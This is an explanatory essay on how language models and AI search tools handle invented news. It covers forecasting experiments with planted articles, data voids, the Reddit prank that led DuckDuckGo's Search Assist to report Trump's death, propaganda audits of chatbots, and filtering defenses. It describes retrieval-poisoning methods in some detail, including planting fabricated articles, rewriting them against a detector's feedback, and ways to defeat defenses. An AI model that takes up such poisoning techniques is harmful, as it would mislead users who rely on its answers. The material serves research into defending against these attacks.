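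Models can also give a confident forecast even when their explanations mention a problem with the news. The researchers gave them two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions. For Texas Instruments, one reported an $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple and the other a $2.3 billion antitrust suit. GLM-5.3 Flash had forecast a gain of 0.6 percent without the articles. It forecast a gain of 4 percent when the deal article came first and a loss of 6.5 percent when the suit article came first. Across all such cases, 83 percent of the explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on the direction. The models had to give a number, but their forecasts could have stayed close to zero, as they often did without the articles.

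Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, found a similar gap outside forecasting. They gave small open models misleading documents over several turns of a conversation about health, finance or safety, then asked for a recommendation. Models that acknowledged contradictory evidence were no more likely to give a safe recommendation. Of the four main models, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged conflicts most often and gave the most dangerous advice, while Mistral-7B acknowledged them least often and gave the least dangerous advice. These measurements are rough, because the study identified acknowledgments by searching for words such as "however", and the model that judged danger agreed poorly with human judges. I put more weight on the forecasting results, where the outcome is a number.

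### The end of China's Bitcoin ban

Lu and Zhang ran their experiment on 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes. They used small open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and a much larger archive of 17.4 million news articles. With one invented article favoring "yes", 56 percent of the forecasts below 0.5 rose above it. Three articles raised the figure to 70 percent, and ten raised it to 89 percent. Forecasts repeated with no added articles flipped 12 percent of the time.

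The size of the archive gave little protection, as the search retrieved the invented articles 84 percent of the time from among millions of others. A model then rated articles for relevance on a scale from 1 to 6, giving the invented ones an average of 5.8 and the genuine ones 3.4. An article written with the question in mind looks more relevant than one a journalist wrote for other readers.

One question was whether China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by June 30, which it did not. The market probability was 0.01, and the forecaster's estimate without invented articles was 0.15. When the researchers added five invented articles describing a draft directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, the estimate rose to 0.85. In its reasoning, the forecaster cited "recent confirmed developments" and explicitly discounted the base rate, meaning how often such things happen.

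Much of the error came from the forecaster's starting probability of 0.15, which was 15 times the market's estimate of 0.01. The forecaster moved from 0.15 (odds of about 0.18) to 0.85 (odds of about 5.7), so it treated the articles as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 32. If it had started from 0.01, the same evidence would have raised its probability only to about 0.24. Getting from 0.01 to 0.85 would have required a likelihood ratio of about 560.

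The likelihood ratio of the evidence was also much lower than 32. Four of the five articles passed the relevance check. Four independent reports with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 each would have a combined ratio of 32, but these four came from one fabricator and should count roughly as one report. A single report of that strength would raise a probability of 0.15 to 0.30, or a probability of 0.01 to about 0.02.

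Even a genuine draft directive would not have justified a probability of 0.85. The government would still have had to adopt it before the deadline, and governments often delay or abandon drafts. If the directive was the only likely route to lifting the ban, the forecaster needed to be at least 85 percent sure that the draft existed and at least 85 percent sure that adoption would follow in time. The forecaster's reasoning used the word "confirmed" only for the draft's existence, which nobody had confirmed.

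Even crude articles could change a forecast. One article, written for the question of whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, announced a bankruptcy filing and quoted "Jane Doe" of "XYZ Investment Bank". Five invented articles raised the forecast from 0.15 to 0.95.

Lu and Zhang also tried to prevent this kind of error by telling a second version of the forecaster that most such questions resolve to "no", that base rates deserve heavy weight, and that single-source reports deserve skepticism. This version also selected articles more strictly. It did better on ordinary news, but five invented articles moved 77 percent of its forecasts, compared with 74 percent for the first version. Lu and Zhang blame the stricter selection, which removed genuine articles faster than invented ones. The instructions may also have contributed, because they allowed a large change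 in the forecast when reports described "concrete, confirmed developments", and invented news is usually written that way.

These forecasters were poor even without fabricated articles. Only 15 percent of the questions resolved to "yes", and answering 0.15 every time would have scored 0.127. The first version scored 0.250 with genuine news, the same as answering 0.5 to everything, and 0.159 with no news. On their own, these results would be weak evidence about better systems, but much stronger models also reversed most of their opposed forecasts in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, so skill at forecasting does not seem to remove the problem.

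### Whether the publisher's name matters

Lu and Zhang put three kinds of publisher label on identical articles and conclude that the forecaster ignores the source. The articles shifted the forecasts by 0.215 when labeled as coming from major wire services, 0.212 from obscure sites, and 0.214 from the most common outlets in the archive. A human reader would give more weight to a report from Reuters than to the same report on an unknown blog.

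The model may never have seen the source. The system reduced each article to bullet points before forecasting, and none of the published prompts includes an instruction to name the publisher. If the summary left the name out, the label could not have affected the forecast. That would still be a flaw in the system, but it would be weak evidence of how models treat a source they can see.

Metales and colleagues found that three differently worded reports of a false claim were no more persuasive when attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News than when attributed to invented outlets. The Gemini models had already accepted every claim from the invented outlets, so their acceptance rate could not have risen. Llama 3.2's rate could have risen, but it stayed at 34 percent. When the three reports were identical, the famous names lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76 to 50 percent, perhaps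 because the model treated matching text from three rival agencies as suspicious.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran a far larger test, with 13 models and about 670,000 trials. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. When a more reliable and a less reliable site made the same claim, the more reliable one changed the model's answer more only 51 to 52 percent of the time. A site's popularity had slightly more influence than its reliability, and larger or newer models did no better.

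The models' ratings of the sites' reliability correlated moderately with expert ratings (0.41). When the models were asked for a rating before the final answer, reliability affected their answers somewhat more, but the answers still did not fully reflect the ratings. This resembles the behavior of the forecasters that judged an article fabricated in one conversation and relied on it in another.

Source labels affect models' answers when two sources disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations, each with a made-up source. Most models preferred government sources, then newspapers, and then individuals and social media users. Repeating the less preferred source's version was enough to reverse this preference.

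The difference in method probably explains much of the difference in results. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two sources, while the other experiments usually gave them just one claim to accept or reject. Invented news mostly resembles the second case. Newspapers don't report that the State Council did not draft a directive this week, so the model has no competing report to prefer over the invented one.

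### What protection costs

*One Fabrication Is Enough* also tested two defenses. The first was a filter that used the model to flag retrieved passages as fabricated and then removed them. The second divided the archive into eight parts, made a separate forecast from each and reported the median, so no single article could affect more than one forecast. On the stock questions, with one invented article, the filter cut reversals from 74 to 23 percent and the divided archive cut them from 82 to 14 percent.

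Both defenses also affect the system when no invented article is present. With the two combined, 29 percent of decisions changed, compared with 9 percent when the researchers reran the undefended system. The filter discarded 39 percent of the genuine passages. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62 to 76 percent, and each forecast took 48 model calls, compared with one for the simplest system.

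The researchers found no measurable loss of accuracy from either defense alone, but their test could hardly have detected one, because the undefended stock forecasts were right only about half the time and had little accuracy to lose. The amount of genuine news discarded is a better guide to the drawbacks of filtering. The filter removed 47 percent of the genuine fresh articles in the control test, compared with 34 percent of genuine passages in general.

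A determined fabricator could defeat either the filter or the divided archive, and with more effort could defeat both together. Lu and Zhang concluded the same about each of three defenses they tried on their own system. These defenses still make deception harder, and the filter and divided archive worked well against a single article by a fabricator who didn't know about them.

Only a company that controls its archive can divide it into parts. The two deployed designs search the open web, so they can use only the filter, which tends to discard real news as well.

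## What a web search settles, and what it does not

The usual advice for a model faced with surprising news is to look it up. Independent reports of the event make it more likely to be real, and finding nothing where there should be a great deal of coverage makes it less likely. An empty search is often the better protection against an invention, because someone who can easily publish a false page can rarely get the story into every major newspaper.

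### When finding nothing counts as evidence

A search can replace some of the evidence that a model loses at its cutoff. In the earlier formula, M measured how strongly a model's failure to remember a change counted against the change being real. A search that finds no independent report counts against it in the same way. If a search would find such a report for 99 percent of real changes, the chance of finding none is 0.01 when the change is real and close to 1 when someone invented it. Finding none therefore divides the odds that the change is real by about 100.

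The table applies this to the chief executive example, in which the probability was 0.59 before any search. The chances in the middle column are illustrative.

| Reported change of chief executive | Chance that a search finds an independent report if the change is real | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Large listed company, a week ago | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Mid-sized company, a week ago | 0.70 | 0.30 |
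| Small private firm, a week ago | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Any company, five minutes ago | 0.05 | 0.58 |

An empty search result nearly disproves the first claim but is very weak evidence against the last two. A model that answers "I found no reports of this" in all four cases is accurate each time, but the user also needs to know whether reports would be expected if the claim were true.

An empty search is also evidence only if the search works. After a gunman tried to assassinate Trump in July 2024, X users shared screenshots of a supposed conversation with Meta's chatbot. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) reports that the chatbot said it had searched for the latest news and "didn't find anything about an assassination attempt on him today." The users took this as proof of censorship. Few events that year received more coverage, so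 if the screenshots were genuine, the empty result was probably due to a failed search or an outdated index rather than censorship.

### Data voids

Searches are least reliable when the only relevant pages come from the people who invented the story. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) named this problem in *Data Voids*. A data void is a search query for which the relevant material is limited, missing or deeply problematic. Most voids do no harm until something makes many people search for the same words at once. Manipulators may then fill the void before anyone else does.

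Golebiewski and boyd (2019) describe five types of void, starting with breaking news. In July 2024 an attacker murdered three girls in Southport, England. Police did not immediately name the suspect, who was 17, so there was no correct name online. A website called Channel3Now published a false one. Regent (2026) reports in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* that the Alan Turing Institute traced the site to someone trying to earn money from it. Regent also reports that there are now more than 2,000 AI-written sites that look like news. Anyone who searched for the suspect's name in those first hours would have found the false one and copies of it.

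A real event usually leaves a data void, a lack of reliable search results, for only a few hours, until reporters cover it. The void around an invented event can last much longer, because nobody writes about something that did not happen unless a fact-checker notices the story. A fabricator can also create a void on purpose with a new combination of words. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls people who built up material around new terms. They wanted a reader who searched for a term to find a whole set of pages that seemed to support one another, rather than any one website.

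A search can hit a void even when it names a famous person, because a void is a lack of material on the specific query. Trump is among the most written-about people alive, but in the spring of 2026 hardly anyone had written about Trump and rabies.

### How a prank became a search answer

The Reddit group behind the rabies story, r/poisonai, started in January 2026. Its members posted fake obituaries for Vance, forged posts from Trump's social network and dozens of comments that treated his death as real, according to Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje* (2026). An article dated June 7 on the WKNA49 site then claimed that Trump had died too, after Vance bit him.

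Later that month, someone typed "when did trump die of rabies" into DuckDuckGo. Search Assist answered that Trump had reportedly died on June 7. It cited the WKNA49 article and an ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. The ABC News report did not mention Trump.

DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", according to the AI Incident Database. The company fixed the result and promised updates. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, reports that the AI feature of another search engine, Brave, also repeated the story of Vance's death. A Brave representative replied that no search engine is an oracle of truth, with or without AI, and that users should check sources. That is reasonable advice, but people read a short answer above the results partly to avoid opening the sources.

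Accounts of the case disagree about what WKNA49 is. Tom's Guide calls it "an official news channel". OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, refers to both "fabricated news" and a news channel that spread it. Antipov and Spider's Web describe a site disguised as a local news outlet, and Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) adds that the site appears to run largely on AI.

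The history of the name shows that Tom's Guide was wrong. WKNA-TV broadcast on channel 49 in Charleston, West Virginia, until it closed in February 1955. The call sign WKNA now belongs to a classic hits radio station in Logan, Ohio. The site therefore used the identity of a television station that had been off the air for 71 years. It is unclear whether the pranksters run the site or someone else's software rewrote their posts as news. In either case the story came from r/poisonai, so the article and the Reddit posts should count as one source.

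### Why the living president did not count

If Trump had died on June 7, every major news organization would have reported it within hours. Instead, by June 25, when the false answer made the news, they had published 18 days of reports about what he was doing. This evidence was overwhelming, but the way Search Assist works probably kept it from affecting the answer.

According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist looks for pages relevant to the query and writes a brief answer from them, with links to one or two sources. A report that Trump gave a speech on June 20 is a poor match for a query about dying of rabies. The WKNA49 article matched the whole query, and the ABC report matched everything except Trump's name. There could be thousands of reports on the president's daily business without any ranking above those two.

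The query also presupposed the death and asked only for the date, which the false article supplied. To reject the premise, the model would have had to notice that the ABC report did not support it and that no other outlet had reported the death. Even a page about the June 20 speech would not have stated that the speaker was alive, so the model would have had to compare the date of the speech with the reported date of death and infer that the article was false.

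The model's training did not help either. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools. All of them come from other developers, and most are small models. One is Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training text ends in July 2025, almost a year before the supposed death.

The model could have settled the matter with a second search, this time for anything Trump did after June 7 rather than for more pages about the death. One reliable report of a live appearance would have been enough. This works for any claim that a well-known person has died, and a similar search works for resignations, because someone who has left office stops signing documents and chairing meetings.

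An earlier rumor shows how quickly such evidence can appear. On August 29, 2025, a post on X stated that Trump had died that Wednesday. It gave no evidence and received 13.8 million views, according to PBS's *How Donald Trump's untimely and untrue death unfolded on social media*. Trump had no public events for six days after a televised cabinet meeting on August 26, and people treated his absence as confirmation. But photographers took pictures of him leaving the White House to play golf during those days, and he spoke there live on September 2, according to a fact-check by Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2025). Searching for recent photographs of him that weekend would have answered the question, whereas searching for "Trump dead" would have returned plenty of speculation.

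### Chatbots and state propaganda

The rabies story is a single case, and people heard about it because it was absurd. More systematic tests give a better idea of how often searching fails. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, the US radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event happened, and a leading one that assumed it had.

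In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. They also collected results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of them display. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened with a correct reply, analyzed the premise or the sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. NPR called answers that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted them as failures.

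The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the false stories. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots corrected the premise, and so did Google's AI summary. The search engines' AI summaries did worse overall than the chatbots but debunked most of the stories. Google's usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

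NPR counted an ordinary search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, so its failure count is close to a count of data voids. The chatbots left stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search did, and the AI summaries did so more often.

A likely reason for the gap is that chatbots can search several times and compare the results, while a summary draws on a single query. Chatbots can also search in other languages, so a query that is a void in English may still be answerable. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish; a chatbot found the debunking and summarized it. Caulfield also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again. He finds that this usually improves the answer, though NPR did not test it.

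These results are better than the forecasting experiments might suggest, but the test was easier in one respect, because NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story. All 15 had also spread on both websites and social media. Stories that fact-checkers cover tend to get other reporting too, but a fabricated update about a minor official may get neither a fact-check nor other coverage.

The test also contained no true stories, so a chatbot that denied everything would have received a perfect score. The test therefore did not measure how often the chatbots would reject genuine news. The 180 chatbot answers concerned only 15 stories, so a different selection of stories could have moved the average by several points.

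### Invented events and familiar themes

Some of the 15 stories were more useful than others for judging how models handle invented events. The monastery story gave a false account of a real shelling that reporters had covered, so a search could find reliable pages about who was responsible.

Another story, entirely invented, claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. It came from a video that impersonated the French magazine Le Point. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report by the magazine, which had published no such report. The chatbot did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not find official confirmation.

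Long-running propaganda themes are another case, because a model may have learned about them in training. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others have found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once the fact-checks enter the training data. A model trained on years of articles about Russian attempts to shift blame for attacks may recognize another attempt. That training helps less when the false claim is that a particular person resigned last week. NPR's overall average combines these kinds of story, so the success rate for wholly invented events may be lower than three quarters.

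Wack's working paper found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, as the idea of a data void would predict. NPR similarly found that state-aligned sites appeared more often among Claude's sources when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

In its August 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The Russian influence operation Storm-1516 had made the story up, and the Pravda network had spread it. According to The Decoder, six of the chatbots (Mistral, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity) repeated it as fact.

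Claude had the lowest overall rate of false answers in that audit, at 10 percent, but it was one of the six that repeated the claim about Grosu. One question can't establish a pattern, but the claim was well suited to a data void, since Grosu is little known outside Moldova. When Perplexity repeated the story, it cited social media posts.

### What chatbots gained and lost by searching

The audit also found that chatbots gave more false answers after they began to search the web. In August 2024 the ten leading chatbots gave false answers to 18 percent of NewsGuard's questions and declined to answer 31 percent. A year later they gave false answers to 35 percent and declined none. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* relays NewsGuard's explanation that the models had stopped citing their data cutoffs and now relied on live web searches, which turned up some pages planted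 for them to find.

Most headlines about the audit gave only the rise in false answers. If the remaining answers were all debunks, those rose too, from 51 to 65 percent. Of the 31 percentage points that had been refusals, 17 went to false answers and 14 to debunks. Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 percent, so the questions they had previously declined were probably harder than average.

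Chatbots were correct 65 percent of the time in the August 2025 audit and about 75 percent of the time in NPR's test the following July, but the two tests are weak evidence of any improvement. NPR left out Pi and Perplexity, which had the highest rates of false answers in the audit. The Decoder gives individual 2025 results for five of the six chatbots NPR tested: Claude, Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Meta AI. Those five averaged 29 percent false answers, or 71 percent correct. The stories and the scoring also differed between the two tests.

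### Before and after the fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested models when a search is least likely to help. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their article on it, then asked again afterwards. In August 2026 the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

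That figure is hard to interpret, because Full Fact did not give the total number of questions. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and some entries cover as many as four models. Twenty-seven of the earlier entries concern photographs or videos, such as an AI-generated picture of an airliner window that three models called real. These are mostly failures to identify an image, so they are weak evidence of how models handle a written claim that someone has resigned or died.

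Every model that had been wrong about the airliner picture was right after Full Fact published its article. Grok also corrected itself about an AI-generated image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire, and one Gemini model corrected itself about a claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both referred to Full Fact's articles. In each case, a single reliable page had supplied the missing information. This did not always work, as two Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as genuine.

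A model can correctly report that there is no coverage of one claim and still repeat another from fake articles. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

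Grok made a different kind of mistake. Before the fact-check, it correctly said that the British government had not banned the mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani, but it attributed an invented quotation to him. Afterwards, it dropped the quotation but said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. He took office in January 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's stated cutoff. The model had searched for one recent claim but apparently relied on outdated training for another.

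### What the companies objected to

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used an API, which software developers use to send questions to a model, instead of the apps that most people use. This objection is serious because developers often have to switch on web search themselves, and Full Fact's account does not mention whether it did so for every model. Some models must have had web access, since they cited new articles. OpenAI also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts, which a model may be unable to open, instead of the images themselves. That could explain many of the errors about pictures.

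Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. This was true of two of the three, but the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made several of the errors. Google retested the claims on its own website and reported that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But it ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online. The result shows that Gemini can find a published correction, but it doesn't show that Gemini would have answered correctly before the fact-checks were published.

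Google objected that the questions in NPR's test were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and that many of the answers counted as failures had offered useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint and added that it continuously fixes answers that users report. Few people ask about Ukrainian soldiers in France, but data voids occur around rare questions, and a fabricator can make such a question common by getting people to talk about it. The complaint about context is stronger, because a muddled answer with a good link is less harmful than a plain falsehood. For that reason, when NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only the answers that did not challenge a story at all.

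Microsoft told NPR that it grounds its AI answers in search results and encourages users to check the sources. Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed queries that NPR sent it. Fixing individual answers protects people who later ask the same questions, but not those who ask about new invented stories.

### What makes a search decisive

A search that finds no reports of an event is stronger evidence against it if a real event would have been widely covered. That depends mostly on the prominence of the person or organization. An empty search can all but rule out the death of a president or the resignation of a Fed chair. It is much weaker evidence against a remark by the speaker of a small country's parliament, and very weak evidence against the appointment of a new manager at a family firm. The event itself also matters, since newspapers everywhere would cover Trump's death but might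 ignore a minor appointment he made.

Coverage takes time to appear, so the age of the event matters. In the first minutes, a true report may be as isolated as a false one, so a model should describe the claim as unconfirmed, not false. A few hours without coverage are enough to reject a story about a president's death, but a model might need to allow a week for a change at a mid-sized company. Waiting makes a search that finds nothing more informative, but it also gives other sites time to copy the story, which makes a count of pages less useful.

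The more independent a report is of the others, the more evidence it adds. A model can often trace a story to its origin by checking whether the pages cite one another, share the same details or appeared only after the first one. It can also look for the story on the websites of outlets that the fabricator does not control. This is harder to defeat than counting pages, because even a fabricator who builds a hundred sites cannot add an article to ABC News. The model must open the outlet's real website, since false reports have appeared under the names Le Point and WKNA.

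An official register can settle a claim even when the press has not covered it. A company listed in the United States must generally report a chief executive's departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. A British company has 14 days to notify Companies House, the national register, of a new director. If Norvik were British and Elena Marsh had joined its board in March 2026, the register should have listed her by mid-April. By May, a missing entry would be strong evidence against the appointment, although some small companies file late. Registers sometimes contain false entries, but knowingly filing one is a crime, whereas anyone can publish a web page about Marsh with almost no effort.

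The same kind of check works for many retractions and policy reversals. Publishers normally mark a retracted article on its own page, and central banks post their interest rate decisions on their websites. A model can check either in one step, even if the paper is obscure or the decision is technical. There is no register of what politicians say at meetings, so a model asked about Grosu's supposed remark would have to look for a recording or an account by a reporter who was there.

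## Telling an invented event from a real one without looking it up

A model often has no way to look up a reported event. It can still consider the report's style, whether the details agree with one another and with what the model learned in training, and how surprising the event is.

### Clues a fabricator can copy

Style is a weak clue, because any language model can write like a news agency. *One Fabrication Is Enough* compared each invented article with 200 genuine passages on eight features, such as sentence length and the density of numbers, and kept only articles that did not stand out. Contradictions within a story are a better clue, but a fabricator can reread the story and remove them, and genuine early reports may contain them too.

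Making an invented event fit with background knowledge is harder, though a fabricator can get better at it with practice. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Fake News from Adversarial Feedback*, had GPT-4o insert errors into real news and revise them using a detector's feedback. One real story was about Iran's parliamentary election, the first since the 2022 protests over headscarf laws. GPT-4o first moved the election to Saudi Arabia. The detector rated this version's plausibility at 2.1 out of 10, citing the Saudi king's power to appoint the national council. By the fifth round, the election was back in Iran, but the protests were now about local council policies after a building collapse, and the rating was 9.2. The detector had access to search results. A model without them could have caught the Saudi error from general knowledge, but would have had more trouble with the later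 one.

An invented article written with a language model can also contain outdated facts, because the model's training data ends at its cutoff. Three of the invented articles in *One Fabrication Is Enough* named an officeholder who had already left office, although the instructions required current officeholders and a person had reviewed every article. A detector with a later cutoff could catch this error, but one with the same cutoff would miss it and might doubt a genuine article that names the successor.

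The fabricator also chooses how surprising the event is and can pick something ordinary, such as a new chief executive at a shipping company. Genuine news is often surprising because journalists look for unusual events. Without search, models in the study by Chen and colleagues gave genuine NBC News stories an average plausibility of 7.8, but some scored as low as 3.3. GPT-4 doubted reports about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign and about the White House replying to a Sesame Street character's post on inflation. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes the same weakness in a model that judged news videos by their content alone. In one case, the model treated February 29, 2024, a leap day, as a nonexistent date.

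### Suspicion and discrimination

A model can catch more fabricated articles just by flagging more articles. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to flag from the ability to tell fabricated articles from genuine ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard account. Each article provides some amount of evidence that it is fabricated, and the model flags it if that amount exceeds a threshold. The ability to tell them apart, written d′, is the distance between the average amount of this evidence in fabricated articles and the average in genuine ones, in units of the spread within each group. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

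If H is the share of fabricated articles the model flags and F is the share of genuine ones it flags, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0. A lower c means the model flags more readily. The table shows the effect of lowering c while d′ stays at 1.

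| c | Fabricated articles flagged | Genuine articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| −1 | 93% | 69% |

A test with only fabricated articles would show detection rising from 50 to 93 percent, even though the model is no better at telling fabricated articles from real ones.

Telling a model to be more skeptical may do little more than shift its threshold for calling an event invented. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers tried to make small models favor one answer. The threshold shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, but d′, which measures how well a model tells the two cases apart, shifted reliably in only three. According to Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), people respond similarly to changes in rewards and penalties.

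### What 98 and 46 percent amount to

The forecasting test flagged an average of 98 percent of invented passages and 46 percent of genuine ones, but the rates differed widely between models. The last column below gives the share of flagged articles that would be invented if one article in a hundred were invented.

| Model | Invented passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | d′ | Flagged articles really invented, at 1 in 100 |
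|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 2.2 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 3.0 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 2.7 | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 2.3 | 1.5% |

A perfect score would make d′ infinite, so these values include a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. The true values for the three models with perfect scores may be higher. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged more than three times as many genuine passages as GLM, but most of that gap could come from Sonnet's lower threshold for flagging rather than a difference in how well the two models tell genuine passages from invented ones.

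The models cannot verify an event, but a d′ above 2 means that they clearly distinguish invented events from real ones. They picked the one invented passage out of five 94 percent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9. This task only requires comparing the passages, so a badly placed threshold for calling a passage invented does not lower the score.

False alarms do a great deal of harm when fabrications are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are invented. At their average rates, the models would flag 98 of the invented articles and about 4,520 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 2 percent of the flagged articles would be invented. A flag roughly doubles the odds that an article is invented, because the models flag 98 percent of invented articles and about 46 percent of genuine ones. Only about one in 2,600 unflagged articles would be invented.

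A higher threshold would help, but not enough. If the scores still follow bell curves at the extremes, GLM could flag 1 percent of genuine articles and still catch about 46 percent of the invented ones. Even then, only about a third of the articles it flagged would be invented.

How often a flagged passage is really invented depends heavily on where the articles come from. In the experiment, one passage in five was invented, so about 35 percent of the flagged passages were fabrications. Invented passages could make up a larger share of the search results for a rumor that only its inventors have written about. This share is rarely available to a model, which may misuse it even if it is provided. In *Represented but misread*, the base models adjusted too little when given how common each answer was, and two of the models with further training adjusted too much.

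### The invented event or the machine's prose

Because a language model wrote all the invented articles in the forecasting test, the models may have detected machine writing rather than false events. Detecting machine writing would be of little use against a human fabricator and would penalize honest publishers that use AI.

Older research gives reason to suspect this. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors of the time often labeled machine-written text as fake even when it was true. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), detectors caught machine-written fakes more often than human-written ones, even when trained only on human writing.

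*One Fabrication Is Enough* describes a test in which researchers changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles. Three of the models, acting as a filter, removed 35 percent of the altered articles, compared with 34 percent of genuine passages and 99.7 percent of wholly invented articles. A single false fact in a real report therefore made almost no difference to how often the models removed it. But the altered articles kept most of the original wording and events, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the models recognized the invented articles by their wording or by the events they described.

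The paraphrased copies are more informative. When the researchers added 16 versions of an altered article to the archive, all but one of them paraphrases, 67 percent of the system's runs retrieved at least one, and 38 percent still had one after filtering. With four versions of a wholly invented story, 36 percent of runs retrieved at least one, and only 0.3 percent still had one after filtering. The larger set had an advantage, because a run that retrieved several copies needed only one to survive, but the gap is far too big for that to explain. A model probably wrote the paraphrases. If so, machine wording was not enough to get an article removed.

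The content of the invented articles probably mattered more. They described major events that nothing else in the archive mentioned, though the filter could not detect this because it processed each passage separately. The rules for writing the articles may also have left recognizable patterns, such as the absence of any real journalist or outlet. Actual fabricators don't have to follow such rules, as the video that impersonated Le Point shows.

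When neither the writing nor the content of a report indicates whether it is true, a model can be completely unable to tell false claims from real ones. Metales and colleagues gave models short reports of either false claims about known facts or legitimate updates to them. Three differently worded reports raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of the false claims from 6 to 51 percent and of the legitimate updates from 6 to 53 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them slightly better, accepting 31 percent of the false claims and 41 percent of the updates.

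A better test would use real and invented events from after the cutoff, with both human-written and machine-written reports of each. The 2023 study of detectors used all four combinations, but with small classifiers that are now obsolete. If a current model flagged machine-written reports of real events as often as machine-written reports of invented ones, it would be detecting how the reports were written rather than whether the events happened.

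### Two fact-checking sites, two opposite trends

Chen and colleagues tested models without search on 9,244 claims checked by PolitiFact and 3,212 checked by Snopes. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it rates a random true claim as more plausible than a random false one. Guessing scores 50 percent, and the score does not depend on the model's threshold for calling a claim true.

On Snopes, GPT-4o was nearly perfect on old claims and clearly worse on those from around and after its cutoff at the end of 2023, as expected if it relied on remembered facts. On PolitiFact, scores rose over the years and kept rising after the cutoff, so new knowledge could not explain the increase.

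RoBERTa, a much smaller model with far less knowledge of the world, improved in the same way. Neither removing the speaker's name and the date nor rewording the claims changed the trend. Chen and colleagues read examples and concluded that the false claims had become more sensational and easier to dismiss on common sense. A high score on recent PolitiFact claims may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would judge a sober report that a minister has resigned.

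For a harder test, they used the rewriting process described above on NBC News stories from March 2024, which left 402 pairs of true and false stories. The false versions kept most of the original style and events. Without search, five models scored between 54 and 61 percent after the first round of rewriting and between 49 and 54 percent after the last. GPT-4o had scored 82 to 89 percent on earlier collections of machine-written fake news, which suggests that those collections contained easier clues.

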